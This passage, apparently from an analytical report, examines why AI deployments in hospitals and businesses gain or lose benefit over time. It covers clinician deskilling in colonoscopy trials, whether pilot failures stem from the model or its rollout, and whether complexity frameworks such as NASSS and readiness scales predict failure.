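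A supplier's update can have a similar effect. If the new version gives slightly higher risk scores, a threshold that used to flag 20 patients a day might flag 40, even if the new version ranks patients more accurately. Nurses who had learned to trust the warnings would then have good reason to ignore some of them.

Staff turnover can reduce the benefit without any change in the tool. ICMI describes a call centre that loses 35% of its staff each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only 42% of the staff trained at launch remain after two years. Suppose trained staff follow 70% of the tool's advice and their untrained replacements follow 35%; the share of advice followed overall then falls to about 50%. In the hospital example, turnover on that scale would shrink the reduction in errors from 4.2% to 3.0%.

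The benefit of extra help at launch doesn't always last. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues describe a study of clinics that introduced a computer-based tool for advising patients on their lifestyle. Clinics with a planned programme of training and support did better at first, but their advantage had shrunk after two years. A decline isn't inevitable, though. In another study they cite, ten of eleven clinics continued a new way of treating depression after the research funding ended.

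Changes in patients can also make performance seem to improve. In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often doctors examining the bowel with a camera found a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous) at least 5 millimetres wide. Without AI, less experienced doctors found a polyp this large in 31.9% of examinations at the start of the trial and 36.3% near the end.

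The apparent improvement almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients in the two periods (the odds ratio for finding a polyp was 1.03). The later patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and older people have more polyps. Fewer of the later patients had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that condition. These examinations did not use AI, so drift in a tool cannot explain the result. But a change in patients this large could hide a decline in an AI tool's performance or make a stable tool appear to get worse.

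A tool's measured accuracy can also fall as nurses get better at responding to its warnings. If the ward tool flags a patient, nurses act quickly and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning with no deterioration after it, which an analyst would count as a false alarm.

### Whether users lose skill

Using a tool can also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where doctors had started using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI.

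In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was probably not due to chance. The drop matters because doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer.

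Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. They also said that the decline was greater at centres that started with higher detection rates. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, so changes in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

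The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

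The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both. In the Polish study, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after exposure to AI was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio for finding a polyp was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). An odds ratio of 0.8 would mean a fall in detection from 28% to about 24%, which would be well worth preventing.

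The studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, too few to say much about them individually. In Poland, the doctors worked without AI while their centres were using it routinely, whereas in Norway they had stopped using it. The Polish result may therefore reflect a habit of relying on AI that fades after doctors stop using it, though neither study tested this.

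Skill loss can also make a tool look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a hospital introduces AI. A year later, they find them in 28% of patients when they use AI and 22% when they don't. An evaluator who compared only the two later rates would conclude that AI improved detection by 6 percentage points, although patients are no better off than before the hospital introduced it. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by measuring how well people perform before anyone starts using the tool.

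### When benefits grow

Benefits can also increase after launch. Users may learn which advice to trust, managers may remove obstacles, and the supplier may fix faults. The restaurant chain Checkers & Rally's uses voice AI for 1.1 million drive-through orders a month. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reported in December that the share of these orders needing staff intervention had halved since January.

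The system probably did get better, but regular customers may instead have learned to order in a way it understands, or staff may have become more willing to let mistakes through. A rise in the share of correct orders over the same months would rule out the last explanation, but it would not show whether the AI or the customers had improved.

There is little evidence that people learn lasting skills from working with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Pedersen and colleagues expected the benefit of AI to continue after they removed it, but it did not.

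The average benefit of a tool can rise over time even if no site gets better at using it. Suppose a tool cuts errors by 20% at five hospitals and does nothing at five others, for an average of 10%. If the five that see no benefit stop using it, the average among the remaining users is 20%, and the supplier could truthfully report that the average benefit to its customers had doubled. Evaluators should therefore keep following every site that started, including those that gave up.

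To find out why a benefit is growing or shrinking, a hospital can run the same set of old cases through the tool every month, alongside its checks on live cases.

| What the hospital sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tool gives different answers to the same old cases | The supplier has changed the model |
| Answers to the old cases are stable, but accuracy on new ones falls | Patients or recording habits have changed |
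| Accuracy is stable, but staff follow less of the sound advice | Turnover, alert fatigue or loss of trust |
| Staff do worse than before when the tool is unavailable | Loss of skill, or harder cases |
| The same staff accept more good advice and reject more bad advice | Learning |

Even the last pattern could have another cause, such as an easier season or a clearer screen. A hospital group can check by introducing the tool at its sites in random order over a year. In the twelfth month, some staff will have used it for a year and others for a few weeks, but all will be using the same version at the same time of year. If the experienced users benefit more, the difference is probably due to learning.

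## Whether the model or its implementation is to blame

When an AI pilot fails, commentators often blame the organisation. In *Getting past the pilot*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that executives at a conference put much of the fault on companies' planning, processes and expectations. In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, a Stanford report on 51 successful projects, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) wrote that similar projects took weeks at some companies and years at others, and that "the difference was never the AI model."

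The argument has three premises:

- The model does the task well enough in the place where people use it.
- Successful and failed pilots differ in how organisations implemented them, and not in the model or the task.
- Changing the implementation alone changes the results.

If all three are true of most failed pilots, organisations rather than models cause most failures. Pereira and colleagues cite MIT NANDA in support, although MIT NANDA mainly blamed tools that do not learn. RAND's interviewees named technical obstacles as well as misunderstandings. OpenAI used a milder version of the idea, the "model-implementation gap", to explain why Penda Health's clinics needed more than a capable model.

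### Is the model good enough for the job?

A model can pass a benchmark and still be too unreliable for the job, because the benchmark may test only part of that job. Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims, and each claim takes 20 steps. A model that gets 95% of steps right would do very well on a benchmark that tests steps one at a time. But if its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it would complete only 36% of claims correctly (0.95<sup>20</sup>). A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 82%. A better model could therefore make the insurer's pilot succeed where it had failed, with no change to the organisation.

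The premise holds more often for some tools than for others. Penda's red alerts were mostly sound, so the model there was mostly good enough. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested often chose the wrong action even when given all the facts, so better implementation could not have fixed everything.

The playbook's own figures do not support the word "never". Pereira and colleagues judged the choice of model critical in 19% of projects and unimportant in 42%. For advanced tasks, such as complex coding and compliance analysis, it was critical in 35% and unimportant in 18%. Routine tasks, such as sorting customer enquiries, were the only ones for which it was never critical.

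Even the 42% is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that can swap one leading model for another has learned only that the two are about equally good at its task. A model from two years earlier might not have been good enough.

### What successful projects can show

The playbook's 51 projects come from 41 organisations. Pereira and colleagues interviewed executives and project leaders, and added company documents where they could. To qualify, a project had to be past the pilot stage, in steady use for at least three months, and producing measured value.

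The model was therefore good enough in all of these projects. When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned change management, data quality or process redesign. The study could not have included a project that ended because the model could not do the work, so the 77% figure is weak evidence about why projects fail.

Pereira and colleagues asked about earlier failures and found that 61% of the projects had had them. They sorted the causes into six groups. The percentages for the groups add up to more than 100, so some projects must have had more than one cause of failure.

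| Cause of failure | Share of cases | A typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation was not ready | 35% | Staff rarely use the tool |
| Nobody had recorded essential knowledge | 27% | The model gives generic or wrong answers |
| Legal or compliance teams blocked the project | 18% | Approval takes months |
| The technology broke or was immature | 16% | The system fails at full scale |
| The problem was badly chosen or expectations were unrealistic | 14% | The tool solves a problem nobody has |
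| Talent or sponsorship was lacking | 12% | The project stalls when its champion leaves |

An analyst could classify many of these failures differently. Staff may rarely use a tool because managers introduced it badly or because its answers are poor. A compliance team that blocks a chatbot may be too cautious, or it may have noticed that the chatbot makes things up. The sample also includes only failures that companies later overcame, and companies that met a limit of the technology were probably more likely to give up.

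The main case comparison, between projects that took weeks and projects that took years, is also looser than it sounds. The project that took weeks was a financial technology company's migration of old code. The other two were customer-support projects, which took six months at a technology company and several years at a bank. Pereira and colleagues describe the two support projects as the same use case with the same models. But a retail bank in the playbook, apparently this one, had to remove customers' names and account details before sending anything to an outside model and put them back afterwards, which is harder than answering questions about software. The models may have differed too, since the bank used Google's cloud, while a technology company with a similar support project used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

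A better comparison comes from a translation company that tried twice to use AI for recruiting. The first attempt failed because the team had ignored bias in its screening algorithms and expected AI to repair a broken process. The second time, the chief executive took charge and the team mapped the whole process before building anything. The new system took about a month to build and cut the time spent on each role from three hours to three minutes. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the technology did not explain the different results. But the second system was new software, with automated video interviews and a way of reducing bias. They also do not report which model either attempt used. If the attempts were a year or two apart, the model had probably improved as well.

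Other findings have no comparison group. Every project whose development method was known had proceeded in small steps, and wherever Pereira and colleagues could check, the same executive had sponsored both the failed attempt and the successful one. If most abandoned projects also proceeded in small steps and kept the same sponsor, neither practice explains success. The people interviewed had often led the projects, so they may also have overrated the importance of leadership. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their data are mostly self-reported and skewed towards successes, and they do not claim to show how common success is.

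### Changing the rollout without changing the model

Experiments are more convincing, and a few have varied the implementation while keeping the model the same. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of presenting a model's warnings in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model flagged patients whose predicted risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days was at least 2%. In a random half of 596 visits by these patients, a pop-up interrupted the clinician, and in the rest, a short notice appeared in a side panel.

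Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the notice. They recorded an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits, respectively. The screen design alone made a large difference to uptake, as it probably would on the invented ward.

The trial could not show whether the pop-up helped patients, because Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group within 30 days. The trial did show that implementation changes what clinicians do, but that is only part of the premise.

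*Mapping AI into Production*, by Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), provides evidence on business results from an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every company got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly selected group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

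The companies that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. This is strong evidence that access to a good model is not enough. But the largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of companies, so a typical company may have gained much less. Hospitals also cannot reorganise in a week, as a start-up can.

Changing how staff use AI does not always help. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some employees had a short training session that presented AI as a partner in thinking. The training had no clear effect on the main measure of individual work quality. In a secondary analysis, trained employees had higher odds of producing top-quality work, but the researchers treated that analysis as exploratory.

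Experiments like these are scarce partly because they are expensive. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the firms willing to assign teams or offices to different conditions tend to be large and rich. The results may therefore not apply to the smaller workplaces where most people work.

### Changing the model without changing the rollout

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) instead varied the model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models, each offered through the same kind of chat window. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%, so stronger models improved the result with no change in how they were delivered.

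Quality followed a different pattern. On analytical and writing tasks, graders gave people without AI an average of 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. The strongest models scored above 6 working alone, so people made the strong models' answers worse, although they improved the weak models' answers.

A company that gave its staff a stronger model and measured only quality would have seen no benefit, and could fairly have blamed how staff used it. But this result may depend on the type of work. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that quality rose with the computing power used to train the model. The tasks in the later experiment also took only about 26 minutes on average, and the models had few tools in the chat window.

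Software development is the best example of stronger models changing results quickly. In METR's experiments, developers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025 and probably faster with newer ones. Pereira and colleagues write that by spring 2026 it was not unusual for coding agents to work for days and produce tens of thousands of lines of working code.

Two of the playbook's cases suggest how much this can matter. An insurance software company was quoted 5,000 hours for a team of seven to rewrite an old system, but a team of three using AI finished it in 600. The financial technology company had expected its migration to take more than 1,000 engineers 18 months, but parts of the business began finishing their share within weeks. Both comparisons are with forecasts, which may have been too high. Even so, better management alone is unlikely to have saved so much time, and 2023 models could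 not have done this work.

But software companies were unusually well prepared. Their work was already in digital form, automated tests could catch many errors, colleagues already reviewed each other's changes, and a bad change was easy to undo. A stronger model could fit into this system almost at once.

Published clinical trials cannot keep up with changes in models. The trial by Walsh and colleagues ended in early 2023 and was published in January 2025. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that the trial's model had been making predictions at the hospital since 2019. The Penda trial, published in 2026, tested a tool built on a model from 2024. A disappointing trial is therefore often evidence about a model that a hospital would no longer choose. This is a reason to repeat the trial with a newer model, but not to assume the newer model would succeed.

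### Poor choices, early losses and ordinary experiments

Some pilots fail because the organisation chose a poor use for AI. A tool that writes excellent meeting summaries brings no benefit if nobody needs them, even though the model works and staff may use it as intended. The start-up experiment suggests that choosing well matters a great deal, because the companies that looked more widely for uses did better with the same models.

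A bad choice should not count as a failing of the organisation. If it did, every failure would be the organisation's fault, since the organisation could always have chosen an easier task or waited for a better model. The claim that organisations cause most failures would then be true by definition, and would not help anyone decide whether to change the model or the rollout.

Another possibility is that many "failures" are early losses before a gain. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) studied technologies used across the whole economy, such as computers. These technologies need complementary investments, such as redesigned processes and new skills, which national accounts measure poorly.

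Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a month. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten build something valuable, but the accounts don't record it. When they return to their old jobs, the redesigned process lets the 100 employees produce 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the real improvement over the original 100 units is 20%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

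The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if intangible investments related to computer hardware and software were counted. In the 2018 working paper, they found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

The losses can also be real, not just a matter of accounting. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with a 1.3% fall in productivity at first. When they used a method designed to isolate cause and effect, the estimated losses were much larger for some businesses. Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. About half the loss at older factories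 was linked to their dropping management practices that had worked well.

If AI pilots follow the same path, a company that judges one after three months will see the cost of redesigning the work and almost none of the return. It would then be wrong to blame the model and too early to blame the organisation. But the manufacturing data cover older kinds of AI, and the figures for later growth leave out companies that closed. The playbook is not good evidence of a J-curve either, although Pereira and colleagues say it captures one. They did not track productivity over time, and one of their cases, an invoice-processing system, reached production in eight weeks.

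A manager can also use the J-curve to excuse any failure by promising that the benefits will come later. The explanation becomes testable if the team states at the start what it is investing in, when the benefit should appear and what should improve before then.

Other pilots fail because they are experiments. An executive at a food delivery company told Pereira and colleagues that probably 90% of its pilots and tests fail. The company keeps adjusting them until it finds some that work, and the playbook counts it as a success. At the conference Oreskovic covered, Sean Bruich, chief technology officer of the drug company Amgen, similarly said that companies should try many ideas and be strict about which ones go further. Nobody is to blame when a cheap trial fails quickly and gives a clear answer, but it is harder to excuse a pilot that runs for a year and ends without anyone knowing whether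 the tool worked.

### Why the blame cannot be divided

Even with perfect data, it may be impossible to say how much of a failure is due to the model and how much to the rollout. A hypothetical company measures a tool's benefit by the hours it saves each employee per month. A light rollout means a login and a short video, while a thorough one includes coaching and a redesigned process.

| | Light rollout | Thorough rollout |
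|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| **New model** | 3 hours | 12 hours |

The company has the old model and a light rollout, so it saves 2 hours when it could save 12. A consultant who upgrades the model first gains 1 hour, then 9 more by improving the rollout, and so attributes 90% of the shortfall to the rollout. A consultant who improves the rollout first gains 4 hours, then 6 more from the new model, and so attributes only 40% to the rollout.

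Both calculations are correct. The new model alone adds 1 hour and the thorough rollout alone adds 4, but together they add 10, so the other 5 hours cannot be credited to either change alone. Using ratios does not solve the problem. The new model alone multiplies the benefit by 1.5 and the thorough rollout alone multiplies it by 3. Combining those ratios would give 9 hours, but the actual total with both changes is 12.

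One convention, the Shapley value, averages each change's contribution over every possible order. It credits the model with 3.5 hours and the rollout with 6.5. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of AI in software teams, uses this method and describes it as a fair way to split such effects. The method treats both changes alike, but its rule for sharing the 5 hours doesn't show what caused them.

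In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3. The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model and used a computer to score how closely the images matched the original.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
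|---|---|---|
| **DALL-E 2** | Starting point | +0.0020 (could be chance) |
| **DALL-E 3** | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the improvement to the model and the rest to people adapting their prompts. This split counts the model's effect first. If the prompts' effect is counted first, prompts account for only 12% of the improvement and the model for 88%. Counting the model first is reasonable here because people adapt to a new model after they get it. But the users' share, about half, measures only how much of the improvement people would lose if they kept their old prompts.

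The invented company can still decide what to do next, because a better rollout would now add 4 hours and a better model only 1. It should improve the rollout first unless that costs more than four times as much as upgrading the model. A company that already has a thorough rollout should upgrade its model, which would add 6 hours. The advice to fix the organisation first may therefore be right for many companies, but not for those that have already done so.

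### A trial that varies both

Researchers would have to vary the model and the rollout separately in the same trial to measure how the two interact. An insurer with 60 claims offices could randomly assign 20 to a light rollout, 20 to a thorough one and 20 to no tool. In the 40 offices with the tool, the software would randomly give each employee the old or the new model, with the same interface for both. Reviewers who did not know which model each employee had would check whether claims were settled correctly, and logs would record how long each claim took and whether staff followed the tool's advice.

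The insurer would assign rollouts to whole offices because colleagues share what they learn from coaching. It would have to define the thorough rollout and its cost in advance, and make sure the supplier did not update either model during the trial. Claims suit this trial because errors are frequent enough to count, unlike treatment failures at Penda. The trial would still need to be large. If the insurer assigned every employee separately to one of the four combinations of model and rollout, detecting an interaction would take about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

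Such a trial would settle the question for one job and two models, but not for most failed pilots. To learn about those, researchers could recruit a broad sample of pilots that companies were about to cancel and continue them all for another year. They would randomly assign each pilot a stronger model, a better rollout, both or neither. Pilots that recovered with neither would have needed only more time, as the J-curve predicts, or better luck. If many more recovered with a better rollout than with a stronger model, the evidence that organisations are to blame would be much stronger than it is now. Pilots that failed even with both would probably have been poor uses of AI or have involved jobs that no current model can do.

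## Whether complexity ratings and readiness scores forecast failure

After a pilot fails, it may be impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the rollout. A warning beforehand would be more useful, and it might come from frameworks that rate a project's complexity or from questionnaires about how staff feel about a coming change.

### Seven domains and three ratings

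*Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) introduced the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) to explain why so many health technologies never get past a small demonstration. Like CFIR, NASSS sorts the influences on a project into domains, but it also rates each domain as simple, complicated or complex. A simple domain has few parts and behaves predictably. A complicated one has many interacting parts. A complex one is unpredictable and keeps changing, so a team cannot deal with its parts one at a time.

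| Domain | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A well-understood illness | An unpredictable or high-risk illness |
| Technology | Dependable and ready to use | Unreliable, or tied closely to other systems |
| Value proposition | A clear business case and proven benefit | An implausible business case, or doubts about safety or benefit |
| Adopters | No change to anyone's role | A threat to professional identity or jobs |
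| Organisation | One well-led organisation with money to spare | Several organisations with conflicting aims |
| Wider context | Rules and funding already in place | Legal difficulties or opposition from professional bodies |
| Adaptation over time | The tool and the service can both change | A rigid plan that discourages changes |

Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British technology programmes for up to three years. They drew on over 400 hours of observation, 165 interviews and 200 documents. They found that complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, while those that were complex in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed".

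That is a lot of observation, but only six programmes on which to test a forecast. The researchers also revised the framework while studying them, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. They tried it on ten more, but only to see whether people working on those programmes found it sensible.

One of the six, the pendant alarm that lets frail people call for help, doesn't fit the pattern well. Pendant alarms were the only technology for patients in widespread use, yet a strict rater could have called them complex in two domains, condition and adopters. Almost all the users had multiple and complex needs, and the alarms usually relied on a network of relatives or friends who could come when called. The alarms may have succeeded because both sites already had an experienced care team to run them, which suggests that an organisation can sometimes cope with complexity it cannot remove.

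### Watson and the AI scribe

IBM's Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is a well-known failure. It began in 2012 and aimed to build a system that would read patients' records and recommend cancer treatments. Herper (2017) reported in *MD Anderson Benches IBM Watson in Setback for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that the centre had put the project on hold. A University of Texas System audit found that the project had cost more than $62 million and that the system did not work with the centre's new records software. Doctors never used it in routine care. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and gave no opinion on the quality of the system's advice.

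Ambient documentation tools, or AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They spread quickly. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) reports that 3,442 doctors at one Californian medical group used a scribe in about 303,000 consultations within ten weeks.

The measured benefits are smaller than that speed might suggest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. In a second randomised trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that a scribe reduced burnout scores.

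These are plausible ratings for the two tools:

| Domain | Watson at MD Anderson | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Complex: cancers vary and mistakes can kill | Simple: the tool writes notes and does not treat anyone |
| Technology | Complex: it had to interpret messy records and connect to other software | Complicated: drafts contain errors and have to reach the records system |
| Value proposition | Complicated: nobody had shown that it improved treatment | Complicated: doctors want less typing, but the savings are uncertain |
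| Adopters | Complex: it advised specialists on their own speciality | Simple: a doctor checks a draft |
| Organisation | Complex: the centre replaced its records software during the project | Simple: one doctor can start without changing a team's routine |
| Wider context | Complicated: the rules for such software were unsettled | Complicated: patients have to agree to a recording |
| Adaptation over time | Complex: treatments and software kept changing | Simple: doctors can edit the draft or stop using the tool |

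The NASSS ratings separate Watson, which is complex in five domains, from the scribes, which are complex in none, but they benefit from hindsight. In 2012 a rater could not have known that the centre would change its records software four years later. The rater would have seen a rich hospital with committed leaders and generous donors, and might well have rated the organisation simple. Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so the technology might have seemed complicated rather than complex. That would leave three complex domains, or two if the rater thought specialists would welcome Watson's advice.

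A cautious rater could have given the scribes a similar score when they were new. Under NASSS, serious doubts about dependability count as complex, and language models sometimes invent details. Tricky legal questions also count as complex, and laws on recording conversations differ between American states. The scribes could therefore have been rated complex in two domains, yet thousands of doctors were soon using them.

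The ratings would probably still have favoured the scribes, but this is an easy test, because most people could guess that a tool that drafts notes is easier to introduce than one that advises cancer specialists. A harder test would be to predict which of 20 similar hospitals would still be using the same scribe after two years.

NASSS also forecasts whether people will keep using a technology, not whether it will help them. A tool can spread everywhere yet save each doctor only a few minutes.

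### Projects rated in advance

*Beyond Adoption* was written mainly for researchers, so Greenhalgh, Maylor and colleagues (2020) turned its framework into practical assessments in *The NASSS-CAT Tools for Understanding, Guiding, Monitoring, and Researching Technology Implementation Projects*. (CAT stands for complexity assessment tool.) The tools are a short introductory version, a long version for planning, a 35-item questionnaire for tracking a project over time, and a set of interview questions. The researchers planned to test them on six projects, including a Swedish dashboard for schizophrenia care and video calls for lonely older people.

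Few other teams have applied NASSS before implementation. *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time* (Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues, 2023) found 57 studies that had used the framework by the end of 2022. Researchers applied it after implementation in 33 of them, beforehand in 15 and during implementation in 8. Only four studies used any of the NASSS-CAT tools. The 15 studies that applied the framework beforehand do not all count as tests of prediction, because a team can use its seven domains to plan interviews without forecasting anything.

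Miao, Rietdijk and colleagues (2022) came closest to a numerical test in *Implementation of Web-Based Psychosocial Interventions for Adults With Acquired Brain Injury*, a review of online support for people with brain injuries and their carers. They rated 45 studies with a clear outcome, of which 37 had achieved their implementation aims and 8 had not. The failures averaged 1.25 complex domains and the successes 0.8. The number of complicated domains was almost the same in both groups, at 3.4 and 3.6.

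Simple domains separated the groups better. Seven of the 8 failures had no simple domain at all, compared with 18 of the 37 successes. Suppose a funder had treated the lack of a simple domain as a warning:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simple domain | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| At least one simple domain | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The warning would have flagged nearly all the projects that failed, but most of the projects it flagged succeeded. With only eight failures, luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the warning about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results.

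Miao and colleagues also took their ratings from the same papers that reported the outcomes. Authors whose project failed have more reason to describe difficulties, which would make failures look more complex. Most papers included little information about the organisation or the wider context, so some projects may have seemed less complex than they were. Miao and colleagues judged that there were too few good studies for a statistical test.

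Comparing sites that use the same technology is fairer, because the differences between them cannot come from the product. Mazzocato, Luckhaus and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Driven Mobile Health Innovation in Cystic Fibrosis Care*, studied an app at nine clinics, where the peak share of patients using it ranged from 16% to 95%. Use was lower where staff saw the value proposition, the adopters and the organisation as more complex. But most of the clinics had had the app for about seven years when the researchers interviewed staff, so low use may well have led some staff to conclude that the app was hard to fit into the clinic's work.

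*Exploring the Role of Complexity in Health Care Technology Bottom-Up Innovations* (Hellstrand Tang, Smith and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a follow-up. In 2020, four Swedish innovators rated the complexity of their own projects, all of which had stalled, and the paper reports the projects' status in 2024. The simplest, a virtual tour that prepares breast cancer patients for radiotherapy, needed no connection to other software. It is still in development with the region's support. Of the three more complex projects, a foot-screening tool for people with diabetes received permission to spread nationally, a new version of the schizophrenia dashboard is entering routine care, and an app that tracks the moods of people with bipolar disorder is no longer an active project in Sweden.

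The simple project survived, but so did two of the three complex ones. Four projects are too few to establish much, and three of the innovators made their ratings largely without input from others involved. They also needed more than 30 one-hour meetings to identify and compare the complexities in their projects, and they spent part of that time agreeing on what the questions meant. A hospital screening a dozen AI tools is unlikely to have that much time.

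A low complexity rating at the start of a project may mean that the project is simple or that nobody has looked closely. Greenhalgh and colleagues drew on Harvey Maylor's earlier research on managers outside health care when they developed NASSS-CAT. In that research, managers who knew little about a project's field typically did not find the project complex until they learned more, and managers on the same project noticed different difficulties. A high rating is probably more informative, because someone has at least found a problem.

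### Readiness and acceptability scales

Questionnaires are much quicker. The best-known readiness scale is Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change (ORIC), which Shea and colleagues introduced in a 2014 paper. Its 12 statements cover whether staff are committed to a change and whether they believe they can carry it out together. Staff rate how far they agree with statements about "people who work here" rather than about themselves, and researchers average the ratings if colleagues give broadly similar ones.

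*Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner and colleagues, 2017) introduced three even shorter scales, with four statements each. The Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM) covers whether people like and approve of an intervention. The Intervention Appropriateness Measure (IAM) covers whether it seems suitable, and the Feasibility of Intervention Measure (FIM) covers whether it seems possible and easy to use.

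All four scales are reliable in the sense that answers to the statements within each scale agree closely. On the usual measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, they score roughly 0.85 to 0.9. The three short scales also gave fairly similar results when people answered them again later.

But a scale can be reliable without predicting later use. Weiner and colleagues developed their scales with counsellors who read about hypothetical situations, so there was no later use to predict. Shea and colleagues did not test whether ORIC scores predicted use either.

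A good score may not predict success. Penda Health's clinicians praised the first version of AI Consult but often did not use it. Staff and patients were keen on the Swedish dashboard, so it would probably have scored well on AIM. The NASSS-CAT workshop found high complexity in every domain except the adopters, and progress was already slow by then. People may approve of a tool even if it links poorly to other software or nobody will pay for it.

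Low scores may be more useful. If most nurses on the hypothetical ward say they could not answer warnings during a shift, the hospital should find out why before launch, even if it doesn't know whether the scale predicts anything, because the nurses have already reported a problem.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a good complexity rating existed. A company plans 100 AI pilots, of which 60 will fail. The rating flags 80% of the failures and 40% of the successes.

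| | Will fail | Will succeed | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 16 | 64 | 75% |
| Not flagged | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| All pilots | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

Three-quarters of the flagged pilots will fail, compared with a third of the others. The flag therefore helps predict failure, but a company that cancelled every flagged pilot would also lose 16 of its 40 successes.

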